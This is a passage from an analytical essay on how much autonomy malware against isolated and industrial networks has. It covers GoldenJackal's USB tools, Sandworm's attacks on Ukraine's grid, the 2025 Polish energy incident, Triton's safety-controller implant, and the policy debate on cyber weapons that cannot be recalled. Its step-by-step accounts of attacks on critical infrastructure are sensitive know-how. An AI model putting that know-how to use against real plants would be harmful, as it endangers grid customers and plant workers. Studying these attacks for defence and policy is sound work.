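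4. The drive goes back to the isolated computer, where GoldenDealer runs the new programs without anyone having to click.

GoldenDealer tests for an internet connection every 15 minutes. If it finds one, it fetches programs from the server and puts them on USB drives. If it doesn't, it looks for programs on the drives. It thus responds to the loss of the link by waiting for commands to arrive by another route. The server can also address a program to particular computers by identification number, so the operators still decide what runs on which machine.

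GoldenJackal used the later set of tools between May 2022 and March 2024 against a government organisation in a European Union country. Some of the tools gathered files from USB drives, others passed files around the local network, and others sent them out through Google Drive or Outlook email accounts.

One of the collecting tools, GoldenUsbCopy, read its selection rules from a settings file. Its apparent successor, GoldenUsbGo, had the rules written into the program. It took any file whose name contained words such as "pass" or "login", as well as certain types of documents and scripts if they were no larger than 20 megabytes and had changed within the past 14 days. Another tool discarded emails from a list of senders, many of them newsletters and press offices. ESET remarks that the attackers must have been operating for some time to build such a list.

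The newer collector was simpler than the older one and left less to adjust after release. All of this is fairly crude, preprogrammed autonomy. A missing command link doesn't explain this design well, since the organisation's network had computers that could send files out over the internet. The attackers probably found fixed rules good enough for picking out documents. The list of senders shows how they could improve such rules by reading what came back and changing the next version.

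### Radio implants

The US National Security Agency's hidden radio transceivers are a faster alternative to USB drives. David Sanger of the New York Times, which reported on them in January 2014, told PBS News Hour that a briefcase-sized relay station could pick up data from such a device and let the agency insert malware.

Sanger went further about Iran, saying that his reporting on the American programme against its nuclear enrichment had made it clear that "some device like this" had carried traffic back and forth. If he is right, the people behind Stuxnet may at times have had a two-way link to computers that Symantec's analysts assumed nobody could reach. He did not say when or to which machines, and he had withheld some details at the government's request. A radio in one laptop would not have let anyone operate the plant's controllers in real time, but his account makes it less certain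 that isolation led Stuxnet's developers to build so many decisions into the worm.

IEEE Spectrum's *Why the NSA Spying on Offline Computers Is Less Scary Than Mass Surveillance* points out that agents with portable equipment have to be nearby even once the hardware is in place. The NSA's 2008 catalogue lists two types of device. Transceivers can send and receive, while transponders, which might cost as little as $30, only answer when an agent points a radar unit at them. The transponders in the catalogue pick up keystrokes, screen images or speech, so they would let an operator watch a computer but not command it.

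ESET found no actual or suspected case of covert physical transmission in any of the 17 frameworks it studied. Academic researchers have shown many ways to get data across an air gap without a drive, but according to ESET, nobody has publicly analysed a confirmed use of one in a real attack. The radio implants are known from leaked documents and press reports. They may be rare or just hard to find.

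### Tools that nobody has found

These cases include only tools that somebody discovered, and tools with a command channel are probably easier to discover. ESET learns of new malware largely from reports that its products send back, and computers in an air-gapped network send none. A tool that passes data through a connected computer has to be on a machine where security software may detect it, while a tool that enters the network and never sends anything back may leave no trace outside.

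In the GoldenJackal investigation, for example, ESET saw three of the 2019 tools running on an internet-connected computer. It never saw the program that must have copied files from the isolated computer to the drive, and had to infer that it existed. The attack took place two years before ESET published its survey but isn't among the 17, because ESET identified it only after finding the later tools in May 2022. Schneier's *Ramsay Malware* reports that ESET said it could not determine how the operators of Ramsay, which is among the 17, got stolen documents out.

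ESET's definition of air-gapped malware narrows the sample further because it excludes programs that enter an isolated network, act on stored rules and have no channel back. fast16, the tool that falsified weapons simulations, would be excluded on present evidence, since its analysts describe no way for it to exchange messages with an operator across an air gap. The survey therefore can't show what proportion of tools for isolated networks work without orders, but it does show that several capable groups found a way to send orders to such tools.

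Espionage may also need less autonomy than sabotage. A document will usually still be there next week, and a spy who copies the wrong one can request another. A saboteur may have to act on conditions that last for seconds, and a mistake can wreck the wrong machine or expose the whole operation. ESET mentions sabotage in "at least one case" among its 17 frameworks, and Stuxnet is the only one known to have been used for it. Gauss could be a second, but no one is known to have decrypted its payload.

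## 2015–2022: from manual switching to scheduled malware in attacks on Ukraine's power grid

Between December 2015 and October 2022, intruders tried at least four times to black out parts of Ukraine by opening switches in its power grid. In 2015 they opened the switches by hand over a remote connection. In 2016 malware opened them at a set time, and in April 2022 the intruders prepared malware to do the same. In October 2022 they used the victim's own control software.

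The attacks on Ukraine's power grid are close to a natural experiment on the link-loss argument. MITRE's *Sandworm Team* attributes attacks in 2015, 2016 and 2022 to Sandworm, a group that researchers believe works for Russian military intelligence. The country and the type of target stayed the same, while the share of the work that the attackers left to software varied. If lost command links drive autonomy, the attackers should have automated most where their connection was worst. The comparison is far from controlled, because the victims were different companies, defenders learned from each attack, and the 2022 attacks came after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

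All four attacks targeted circuit breakers, the switches in a substation that connect and disconnect power lines. Dispatchers in a control room can open and close breakers remotely with supervisory software, known as SCADA. An intruder who gets onto the control room's computers can use this existing command link to the breakers.

### 2015: opening breakers by hand

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power at three regional distribution companies within half an hour. About 225,000 customers lost electricity for several hours. The fullest public account is *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and SANS, a US security training institute.

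The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. They had emailed staff Office documents containing BlackEnergy 3, malware that connected to their command servers. They then stole passwords and used them to enter the control networks through virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections that staff use to work remotely. The VPNs apparently required only a password. The attackers could now pass for authorised users, and E-ISAC and SANS think they soon moved away from BlackEnergy 3.

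On the day of the outage, the attackers took over the dispatchers' workstations, locked the dispatchers out and opened the breakers through the ordinary control screens. They decided themselves which breakers to open and when. Neither BlackEnergy 3 nor KillDisk, which they used to erase computers, contained anything that could have caused the outage.

The number of substations is uncertain. One company alone reported 30. E-ISAC and SANS gave a total of at least 27 for all three companies but thought it was too low. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a programme at Idaho National Laboratory in the US, puts the figure at over 50.

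The attackers had nevertheless written faulty firmware in advance for the converters that pass commands from the control network to substation equipment, and they uploaded it to several sites in quick succession. They had also changed the settings of a backup power supply in at least one company, so that its offices or server rooms would lose power after its customers did. Thousands of automated or organised phone calls blocked a call centre.

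The faulty firmware prevented dispatchers from closing the breakers remotely, even if they got their workstations back. It presumably also prevented the attackers from sending more commands through the same converters, which they had been using but no longer needed. The attackers also had reason to schedule the shutdown of the backup power supply beforehand, because a blackout in the company's building might have disconnected them as well. The scheduled shutdown may be a small example of autonomy driven by link loss in a mostly manual attack, although the attackers would have caused the loss themselves.

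The attackers seem to have had few problems during the attack. The three companies restored power within hours by switching to manual operation, but had to run their systems under constraints for some time afterwards. The method's main drawback was probably the labour, since each company used a different control program and the attackers had to learn to operate all three.

### 2016: Industroyer

A year later, at 23:53 on 17 December 2016, a Kyiv substation of the national grid company, Ukrenergo, lost power. Slowik (2018) notes that staff switched to manual operation and began restoring power within 30 minutes. The outage affected only the area served by that substation, so it was much smaller than the 2015 outage.

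ESET called the malware Industroyer, and Dragos, a US company that specialises in industrial systems, called it CRASHOVERRIDE. When ESET (2017) published its analysis, it had not confirmed that the December attackers used the malware. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Malware Reportedly Used* (2017) records that ESET later considered this highly probable and that Dragos confirmed it.

Cherepanov (2017), in *Win32/Industroyer*, describes the malware as a set of separate programs. A main backdoor and an additional one gave the attackers access. A launcher started four payloads, each for a different communication protocol common in industrial equipment. A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that devices exchange. Because Industroyer could compose these messages itself, it could send commands to substation equipment without going through a dispatcher's screen.

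The malware began switching breakers at a time the attackers had stored in it. According to Electronic Design's *Dragos issues report on power-grid malware*, the malware's modules could open breakers and then repeat the command in an endless loop, so the breakers stayed open even if staff tried to close them.

Most of the operation still depended on people. For the 2016 attack, MITRE lists a script that tried to log in to a number of computers and a tool that collected passwords. The attackers used these to reach the control network, and they also chose the substation and set the time. Slowik (2018), in *Anatomy of an attack*, calls only the last stage semi-autonomous and complains that analysts had paid far too little attention to the steps that had to come before it.

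In 2019 Slowik reassessed the attack for Dragos and concluded that the short blackout was meant only as a first step. The attackers also tried to disable protective relays, which detect a fault on a line and have the breakers disconnect it. SecurityWeek reports that they had a tool for exploiting a known flaw in a Siemens relay and a wiper that deleted configuration files to slow recovery. On Slowik's reading, they hoped for a wider outage and physical damage. Staff hurrying to restore power would have been reconnecting unprotected equipment, which a fault could have damaged.

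The attack on the relays failed, which matters for judging the automation because each stage of the plan depended on the one before. A person following the attack could have noticed that the relays were still working and perhaps corrected the mistake. A program that only carries out a list of steps can't do this unless its author has written a check and an alternative. The attackers may not have had time to intervene anyway, since the power began to return within half an hour.

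### Why automate an attack on a network you can reach?

The two backdoors are a problem for the link-loss argument. The attackers could exchange messages with their malware through a command server, so they could presumably have ordered it to open the breakers on the night, but they used a stored time instead.

The attackers may have expected to lose their access. After the 2015 attack, E-ISAC and SANS advised power companies to practice cutting off remote connections quickly. If Ukrenergo's staff had done so as soon as the breakers opened, a person working remotely would have lost control within minutes, while a program already inside the network could have kept sending commands. The endless loop fits this explanation. But the additional backdoor suggests that they also prepared by keeping another way in, much as the developers of the espionage worm Fanny gave it a slower route for commands.

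Another, simpler explanation for the loop is that keeping a breaker open while staff try to close it takes fast, constant repetition, which software does better than people whether or not the connection is good.

Saving labour is another likely motive. Attackers who send commands directly to the equipment don't need to learn each company's control program, as they had to in 2015, and can avoid safeguards on the dispatchers' computers. In March 2016, nine months before the attack, E-ISAC and SANS warned that an attacker who faced stricter limits on those computers might issue commands to the system directly. Industroyer did roughly what they predicted, and their prediction had nothing to do with lost command links.

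Industroyer's developers also seem to have wanted to reuse it. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* describes it as a framework that attackers could adapt to grids in other countries, and the company's chief executive, Robert M. Lee, told a conference held by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future that it scaled very well. But it blacked out only one substation, while people working by hand had opened breakers at dozens, so if scale was a motive, it must have been for later attacks.

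The attackers probably wrote software to do the switching mainly because it saved labour and could be reused. They may then have let it start by itself because they feared being disconnected, or because it was convenient to start several programs together. Nothing published about the attack settles which, but fear of disconnection is the weaker explanation because the attackers had a working backdoor.

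### April 2022: a fixed list and a fixed minute

The attackers tried scheduled malware again more than five years later. ESET's *Industroyer2* (2022) describes an attempted attack on a Ukrainian energy company, which ESET investigated with CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team. The attackers scheduled the destructive part for 8 April 2022. They had a new version of Industroyer for the substations and separate wipers for computers running Windows, Linux and Solaris.

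Industrial Cyber's *ESET, CERT-UA respond to Sandworm attack on Ukrainian energy provider* says that Industroyer2 was a single program using only one of its predecessor's four protocols, and that the attackers used a Windows scheduled task to run it at 16:10 UTC on 8 April. The program's build date was 23 March, 16 days earlier.

The attackers wrote the addresses of Industroyer2's targets into the program. Forescout, a security company, found that the program also had a function for discovering one of the addresses it needed, but the copy Forescout examined didn't need the function because that address was already stored. Forescout suggested that the attackers might have used the function earlier, while exploring the network. If so, they found the address beforehand and stored it in the final tool instead of having the program look for it when it ran.

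*Industroyer2, the ampere strikes back*, by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), calls the new version more customisable, while MITRE's *Industroyer2* (2023) calls it static. Both descriptions fit, because the attackers could easily tailor the program to a new victim before building it, but the finished copy couldn't adapt. INCIBE also remarks that attackers seldom reuse malware for industrial systems. Since these attackers did, the reuse explanation for the 2016 design looks somewhat stronger.

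The attackers' connection to the network is less clear. ESET did not know how they first got in or how they moved from the office network to the control network. Someone must have had some kind of access after 23 March to place the program and create the scheduled task. That access may have lasted until the planned attack, or the attackers may have had only a brief opportunity and left a timer because they did not expect another. The second possibility would support the argument that losing command links drives autonomy, but there is no public evidence for it.

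A timer is about the simplest form of preprogrammed autonomy. A person chooses when to attack, and the computer only has to wait. Stuxnet did more, because it checked the state of the enrichment plant for weeks before acting. By contrast, a program set to run at 16:10 will run even if engineers have taken the substation out of service that morning.

How much control the operator gives up depends on the command link. If the attackers still had a working connection on 8 April, they could have deleted the task as late as 16:09; otherwise, their decision became final when they last left the network. The program is the same in both cases, so an analyst can't determine from the timer alone whether anyone could still have stopped it.

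Scheduling also gives defenders time to find the program. MITRE says defenders discovered Industroyer2 before it ran, but Industrial Cyber reports that it ran on schedule. MITRE records no impact on the grid.

### October 2022: the control system's own software

Six months later, Sandworm caused an outage without Industroyer or anything like it. The group probably tripped the breakers by "living off the land", or attacking with software already on the victim's systems, according to *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023), a report by Google's security company Mandiant.

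The group had been in the network since June 2022 or earlier. It reached the control system through a hypervisor, a program that runs several virtual computers on one machine. One of those virtual computers managed the victim's substations. According to Vumetric's *Sandworm, a Russian Threat Actor, Disrupted Power in Ukraine Via Cyberattack* (2023), the attackers may have had access to the control system for up to three months.

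The outage came on 10 October. Two days later, the attackers released a wiper, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT Sandworm Disrupted Power in Ukraine Using Novel OT Techniques* says was meant to hinder the investigation. They spread it with Group Policy, which Windows administrators use to change settings on many computers at once, so they could evidently still issue commands inside the victim's network after the blackout.

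The October 2022 attack broke the trend toward more built-in autonomy that had run from 2015 to April 2022. Sandworm wrote no special program for the breakers, though it had built one only months earlier. Mandiant, quoted in Industrial News' *Sandworm unveiled as October 2022 Ukraine infrastructure hackers*, said the technique saved time and resources. The group may have developed the part of the attack aimed at the control system in as little as two months. Custom malware also gives defenders something unusual to find, and they had just found Industroyer2.

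In the October attack, a person may have opened the breakers one by one, or the attackers may have given a control program a prepared list of commands. The attack is therefore good evidence against a steady trend towards specially built autonomous malware, but weaker evidence that people made more of the decisions at the last moment.

| Attack | Attackers' link | Fixed beforehand | Trigger | Effect | What failed |
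|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | VPN and remote access tools, after more than six months inside | Converter firmware, backup power outage, wiper | People at the control screens | About 225,000 customers; at least 27 substations, perhaps over 50 | Little; staff restored power manually within hours |
| December 2016 | Backdoors and a command server | Grid commands and start time | Industroyer, at the stored time | One substation; restoration began within 30 minutes | The attempt to disable protective relays |
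| April 2022 | Some access to the control network, by an unknown route | Target addresses, start time, wipers | Scheduled task | No outage | Defenders found the malware |
| October 2022 | Access to the control system for up to three months | Perhaps a list of commands | The attackers, through the control software | An outage of unpublished size | No known failure |

The attackers' methods varied far more than their remote access to the targets. They had working access in at least three of the four attacks, including one that used malware on a timer. A change in access probably does not explain why Sandworm automated the switching in 2016 and stopped doing so in October 2022. A poor connection remains a serious possibility only for the April 2022 attack.

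The comparison is also limited because all the victims ran their substations remotely, so an intruder could expect to find a path to the breakers. These cases provide little evidence of what Sandworm would do against a plant with no outside connection.

### Poland, December 2025

A later attack on Poland's grid involved the same mixture of people and software. On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, and a manufacturing company. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, the farms lost contact with the distribution grid's operators but kept generating electricity.

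It isn't clear whether the same group carried out this attack. CERT Polska found that the attackers' infrastructure largely overlapped with that of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. Dragos, in *ELECTRUM*, attributes the attack with moderate confidence to the group behind the 2015 and 2016 attacks in Ukraine, which it calls ELECTRUM.

At the farms, the attackers entered through internet-facing firewalls and damaged the controllers and other devices that connected each site to the grid company. CERT Polska thinks that they automated at least part of this. They attacked the devices in order of network address, and when the attack failed at one address, they did not continue to the next ones in that part of the network, which suggests a simple script with no error handling. The attackers had administrator access to the firewalls at the time, so saving labour, with more than 30 sites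 to damage in one day, explains the script better than a missing command link does.

The attackers also broke into a smaller heating plant serving about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, which took more than three months, explains how. The attackers went from a wind farm's firewall to its mobile router, and from there into a private mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with its equipment. A controller at the heating plant was on the same network, and because any device on the network could contact any other, the attackers could use the controller to enter the plant. They therefore had a live link through a network whose owners regarded it as separate from the internet.

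The attackers explored the plant for a week and returned at about 5:30 on the morning of the attack. They connected to three Siemens controllers one after another, looking at the plant's supervisory system in between. Staff found the controllers stopped and locked with a password, and a steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. The attackers also disabled seven converters and three network switches, and they almost certainly automated this step, judging by the timing of the messages. They failed to connect to some of the motor drives, probably because they hadn't learned enough about them beforehand.

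Staff began repairs at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, and customers never lost heat or electricity. The attackers stayed until about 10:10. Their last visit was to the supervisory system again, most likely to see what they had achieved. They then destroyed the data on the controller they had entered through and later reset the mobile router and the firewall, cutting their own link once they had finished with it, as they had in 2015.

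At the large heating plant, the attackers tried to erase computers with a wiper called DynoWiper. According to CERT Polska, the program had no means of communicating with a command server. Once started, it would overwrite and delete files without further instructions. But the attackers had logged in through the company's VPN that morning, and they started the wiper from one of the company's central servers. When security software stopped it on more than 100 machines, they tried a slightly modified version the same day. Two copies of that version have build times less than an hour apart on the afternoon of the attack, though an attacker could have forged these times.

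The developers did not build a command channel into DynoWiper because the people using it already had one. An analyst who had only the file might reasonably have guessed instead that it was built for a network the developers could not reach.

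## 2017: Triton and the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant

Triton, also called Trisis or HatMan, is malware that intruders put into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017. Like the attackers who used DynoWiper in Poland, they were already inside the company's network and could run programs there by hand. But they also built a command channel inside the controllers, and the code they left there did nothing until someone sent it a command.

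The published evidence mostly suggests that Triton was not autonomous in the way Stuxnet was, although the two usually appear in the same lists. In a 2025 paper, Dragos names both among the early malware that was obviously built for industrial systems, and CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) presents Triton as a successor to Stuxnet and Industroyer. These lists group tools by the equipment they attack, so appearing together does not mean that two tools were similarly autonomous.

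### What a safety system does

A chemical plant has one set of controllers to run the process and another, part of the safety instrumented system, to stop it when it becomes dangerous. Industrial Cyber's *TRITON malware ‘will likely continue’ threatening ICS systems, global critical infrastructure sector* lists the safety system's parts as sensors, logic solvers (the controllers) and final control elements, which include valves. For example, if the flame in a furnace goes out while fuel gas keeps flowing, a sensor detects the missing flame, the controller applies a stored rule, and a valve cuts off the gas without anyone in the control room having to act.

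The controllers also check themselves for faults. They often have several main processors, and their designers try to make them fail in a predictable way. Nozomi Networks' *TRITON* calls safety systems the last line of automated defence against explosions and fires.

This defence is only useful if it still works when the ordinary control system has failed or an intruder has taken it over. An intruder who can reach both systems could push the process into a dangerous state and prevent the shutdown. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) therefore recommends that plants put safety systems on isolated networks and keep the engineers' workstations off all other networks. A one-way gateway can send data from the safety system to other applications that need it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds that staff should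 not plug a laptop from another network into the safety network without cleaning it first.

### From the office network to the safety workstation

The US indictment unsealed in March 2022 does not name the plant. Hart Energy reported that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia and that earlier accounts had identified it as Petro Rabigh, a refinery complex on the Red Sea coast. Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) names Petro Rabigh in its title.

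The indictment charges Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at TsNIIKhM, a Russian defence ministry research institute, and refers to unnamed co-conspirators. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* says the intrusion took place between May and September 2017. These are allegations, though the US government has also publicly attributed Triton to the institute.

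Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* says that the indictment does not explain how the attackers first got into the company's office network. According to E&E News, which interviewed the responders, the attackers got in through a poorly configured firewall. They then used stolen passwords and a historian server, which stores process readings, to reach an engineering workstation in the plant's control system that was also connected to the safety controllers. They installed a backdoor on the workstation and studied how it communicated with the controllers.

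One computer thus connected two networks that, according to FBI advice, should have been kept separate. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* notes that Triton needs unrestricted access to the safety network, either remotely or in person. Because of the plant's existing connection, the attackers could get this access remotely, without anyone carrying a USB drive across an air gap. An intruder may therefore be able to reach a safety network that a network diagram shows as separate.

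### Why the controllers accepted the changes

The controllers were Tricons, from Schneider Electric's Triconex line. Engineers normally have to turn a physical key switch on each controller to "program" before they can load new code. Dark Reading reports that the attackers found some controllers already set to "program" and chose one that supervised burners and sulfur recovery, where a malfunction could have caused explosions or released toxic gas.

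With the key in that position, the remaining protections were weak. Working with Schneider, CISA found that the protocol for programming the controllers required no authentication. Engineers could allow access only from certain network addresses, but an attacker on the programming workstation would have had a permitted address.

The malware also exploited a previously unknown flaw in the controller's built-in software to gain full privileges. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) had said that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in Schneider's products, but CISA's later analysis found the flaw. Schneider fixed it in a version released in June 2018.

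### An implant that waits for orders

One part of Triton runs on a Windows computer and another goes into the controller. In the version CISA analysed, an operator starts the Windows program and gives it a controller's address. The program checks the controller's state, then sends it an installer with the implant attached. The installer waits for a preset time, tests whether the flaw is present and places the implant in the controller's working memory. The Windows program then overwrites the installer with a dummy program and exits.

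From then on, the implant checks one type of network message that the controller would receive anyway. If a message contains the right data, the implant reads or changes part of the controller's memory, or runs code, and then returns the result. It passes other messages on for normal processing. Unlike Industroyer, it has no stored attack time, and unlike Stuxnet, it does not test for a particular state of the plant.

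Once the implant is in place, any device on the safety network can send it commands, even with the key switch in the "run" position. An engineer could have noticed at any time that the key was in the wrong position and turned it, which would have blocked the attackers' normal route for changing the program. The attackers prepared for that by building a second route that the key could not block, rather than by storing the rest of the attack in the controller.

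In *TRISIS Takeaways*, Wylie calls Triton "an access maintenance tool". He points out that attackers who wanted only to shut the plant down could have loaded simple new logic or sent direct commands to the safety system, without installing a new network command.

The implant was not permanent, because a full reset of the controller erased it.

### Two shutdowns that nobody ordered

The attackers first installed a version of Triton in June 2017. Dark Reading reports that the safety system detected the malicious code and started an emergency shutdown within minutes. Several weeks later, the attackers put malware on the historian server to steal more passwords, then installed an updated version of Triton on another controller.

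The second shutdown came at 7:43 p.m. on 4 August, when two emergency shutdown systems took part of the complex offline, according to SEJ's *The Inside Story Of The World's Most Dangerous Malware*, which reproduces the opening of the E&E News account. Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022) says the refinery was down for several days.

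The FBI blames software bugs in Triton for the shutdown, in which several controllers detected an anomaly and the plant automatically went into a safe state. CISA's tests found one bug of a kind that could cause this. The Windows program was written to make up to three attempts to load its code, but any attempt after the first made at least one of the controller's main processors fault. Neither agency identifies this as the cause in Saudi Arabia. If it was, a simple retry rule exposed an operation in which the attackers made the important decisions themselves.

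FireEye, the security company that investigated the attack and owned Mandiant at the time, also thought the shutdown was an accident, judging with moderate confidence that it happened while the attacker was developing a capability for physical damage (quoted in Security Affairs). According to the quotation in CircleID (2017), the attacker had remote access to the safety workstation and deployed Triton from there.

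Investigators at the plant did not know this at first. Petro Rabigh called in a team from Saudi Aramco, which owned 37.5 percent of the company. One member, Julian Gutmanis, told E&E News that the plant was in a "state of panic" and that nobody could rule out an insider. Giles (2019) describes Gutmanis's alarm at finding that the attackers could take over the safety systems. Technicians at Schneider initially mistook the malicious files for ordinary plant software, according to CyberScoop's *Trisis has the security world spooked, stumped and searching for answers*.

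Because their connection still worked, the attackers could see that the June attempt had failed, steal more passwords and return with a revised tool within about two months, but the second attempt also failed. After August they broke into the company's network again and searched a file server for information on how the refinery had responded. FireEye responders later found the same group using new custom tools at a second critical infrastructure facility. The Justice Department alleges that the group also tried and failed to enter the computers of a US refinery company between February and July 2018.

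### What the software decided

| Decision | How the attackers settled it in Triton |
|---|---|
| Where to spread | The operator supplied a controller's address; the software could also search the network for controllers |
| Which machine is the target | The operator chose it; code checked whether the flaw was present |
| When to act | Code delayed the installation by a preset time; the implant then waited for the operator |
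| What effect to produce | Unknown; the implant carried out the commands it received |
| When to stop | The operator; the installation code cleaned up after itself |

The first row is the least certain. According to Dark Reading's summary of the indictment, in August the malware "had copied itself" to other safety controllers within hours, which sounds like a worm. CISA's analysis describes a program that a person runs against one address at a time. CISA worked from the code, so its analysis is the better guide to how the known samples operate. Both accounts could be true if the attackers ran the program several times or wrote another script to run it repeatedly, since a journalist might well describe either as copying. Even if this version did spread by itself, it did so among controllers that its operators could reach.

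The software's other automated decisions all concerned installation. It had to check the controller, wait, test for the flaw and clean up, steps that most developers would automate on any network. Triton's preprogrammed autonomy was low, well below Stuxnet's and probably below Industroyer's.

### The missing last stage

The attackers' plans for the implant are unknown. CISA thinks they very likely developed another component, or separate malware, to attack the ordinary control system at the same time, and wrote that it "has not yet been revealed". One file in Triton contains functions that the rest of the malware doesn't use. CISA could not tell whether the file came from that missing component or from an unrelated project.

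One argument that the attackers intended physical damage is that they already controlled the system that runs the process and could have stopped the plant from there, but went on to the safety controllers. Tripwire attributes this reasoning to FireEye. The indictment alleges that the attackers designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal, so that they could damage the plant and injure people nearby. Robert M. Lee of Dragos made the strongest claim, calling Triton "the first piece of malware specifically designed to kill people", according to SecurityWeek.

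Disabling a safety system puts lives at risk, and it is hard to think of a harmless reason for doing so in secret. But the recovered implant contains no routine for causing an explosion or a gas leak. Midnight Blue (2018) reports the belief that the activity was consistent with a state preparing for an attack, which implies that the attackers may have wanted the option of causing damage later. Lee's description is a reasonable guess about their purpose, but the code alone can't confirm it.

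The gap also limits what Triton can show about autonomy. The implant could run any code the operators sent, so they could have used it to install rules that acted without further commands. An attack on both systems might have needed such rules, since a dangerous condition in a chemical process can develop faster than a remote operator can respond. Triton's command channel might then have been a way to deliver an autonomous attack. It might also have been mainly a development tool, used to read the controllers' memory and test changes until the attackers understood the controllers well enough to leave fixed instructions.

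### A link instead of stored decisions

On the available evidence, Triton fits the link-loss argument as the opposite case to Stuxnet, because the attackers had a connection and left the important decisions to people. The evidence would be stronger if the same group had also attacked a plant it could not connect to and automated more of that attack, but no such case is publicly known.

The command link was also fragile because the implant could not contact a server on the internet by itself. Orders had to pass through the office network, the control system and the safety workstation, and a break at any point would have cut the operators off. If Petro Rabigh had disconnected the safety network with the implant in place, it would have stayed in memory and waited, unless the attackers had left a program on a computer inside that network to send it commands. Stuxnet would have continued its attack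 cycle in the same situation. An attacker who expected the plant to disconnect in a crisis would therefore have had to add something to Triton, and a program on the workstation set to send commands on a stored date might have been enough.

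## 2012–2023: strategists, lawyers and defence researchers on weapons that cannot be recalled

In 2012, strategists and lawyers began discussing malware that its operators could not reach, with Stuxnet as their main example. Most asked whether a state should release a weapon it cannot recall. Few asked why Stuxnet's developers had made it act alone, so the debate is more useful for understanding the consequences of a missing command link than for testing the claim that missing links cause autonomy. The main exception was a group of NATO and US Army researchers, who argued explicitly that the loss of command links drives autonomy, but they were discussing defensive software.

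### Stuxnet as the "first autonomous weapon"

AFP's *Cyber experts warn of 'intelligent weapons'* (2012) quotes an early warning by Enn Tyugu, an IT expert at NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, from the centre's conference that June. He predicted that intelligent cyber weapons would be hard to control. He thought their users would find it practically impossible to verify their safety by formal methods, meaning mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified. He also worried that programs built to counter malware like Stuxnet could act independently and might start a conflict themselves. These problems can arise even when the command link works, because an operator still has to notice a program's mistake before correcting it.

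Jason Healey directed the cyber programme at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In *Stuxnet and the Dawn of Algorithmic Warfare*, probably from late 2012, he argued that Stuxnet was apparently the first autonomous weapon, because an algorithm, not a person, decided whether it would attack. He thought its developers had three reasons to be confident about leaving people out of that decision. They had tested it to destroy only equipment that met criteria found in one place. It operated in a closed network, which they had no reason to expect it to escape. It would also deactivate itself if something went wrong or they lost contact completely.

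Healey considered this confidence largely justified, since the worm did no physical damage as it spread around the world. But he doubted that Russian or Chinese developers would be as careful, and he wanted a public debate about whether cyber weapons should decide for themselves when to destroy something.

The technical evidence supports his first reason better than the other two. The worm had to spread from outside organisations to reach the plant, so its developers can hardly have relied on a closed network to contain it. Its end dates also didn't apply to the sabotage code in an infected controller, so that code would have kept running if the operators lost contact with Natanz.

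The claim that Stuxnet was the first such weapon is also doubtful. According to Undark's *Forget Killer Robots* (2018), the US Navy temporarily deployed an anti-ship missile in the 1980s that could hunt and attack ships by itself. The sabotage tool fast16 may also be older than Stuxnet.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who wrote *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, told Undark that cyber systems have been autonomous since the first computer worm copied itself. He finds autonomy more urgent and harder to grapple with in cyberspace than in physical weapons, and he described cyber weapons as the most frightening part of his book.

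By Scharre's standard, a worm that copies itself across an open network is autonomous even if its author can reach every infected machine. The same article quotes Scott Borg, head of a research institute on cyberattacks, who says that programs that could be called "intelligent autonomous agents" do most of the work of cybercriminals, such as stealing data and locking people out of their computers. Most of the victims are online, and the criminals presumably automate because they have so many targets. Lost links explain a smaller share of autonomy when the term is defined more broadly.

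### Did anyone let the program decide?

An obvious reply to Healey is that people made all of Stuxnet's choices. They picked the plant, described its equipment and fixed the conditions for an attack. The program then compared readings with a list. On this view, fixed rules are only automation, and a person still makes the decision, but earlier.

The disagreement is partly about what "select" means. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense adopted its first policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09. As quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Stuxnet 0.5 scored the cascades of centrifuges and attacked the top six. Its developers chose the scoring formula but may not have known which six cascades it would pick, so it selected targets in a limited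 sense.

*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), the report of a NATO workshop held in Prague in October 2017, places agents on a scale of autonomy, from preprogrammed ones to systems that plan and learn. Stuxnet belongs near the preprogrammed end.

The reply seems right about responsibility. Someone wrote the rules and can answer for them, and testing can show fairly well what a program with fixed rules will do in a given situation. Tyugu's worry about verification applies mainly to programs that learn. But the reply doesn't solve the problem of recall, because a person who decides earlier has to rely on older information. An operator who can't reach a network can't stop either a simple timer or a learning agent there.

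In a 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Vignard tried to connect this debate with the one about armed robots. The paper followed a meeting in November 2015 but mentions events of October 2017. Governments were discussing autonomous weapons and cyber operations in separate UN groups, and almost no officials took part in both. The groups on cyber operations met behind closed doors and had not discussed "meaningful human control", a prominent idea in the talks on autonomous weapons.

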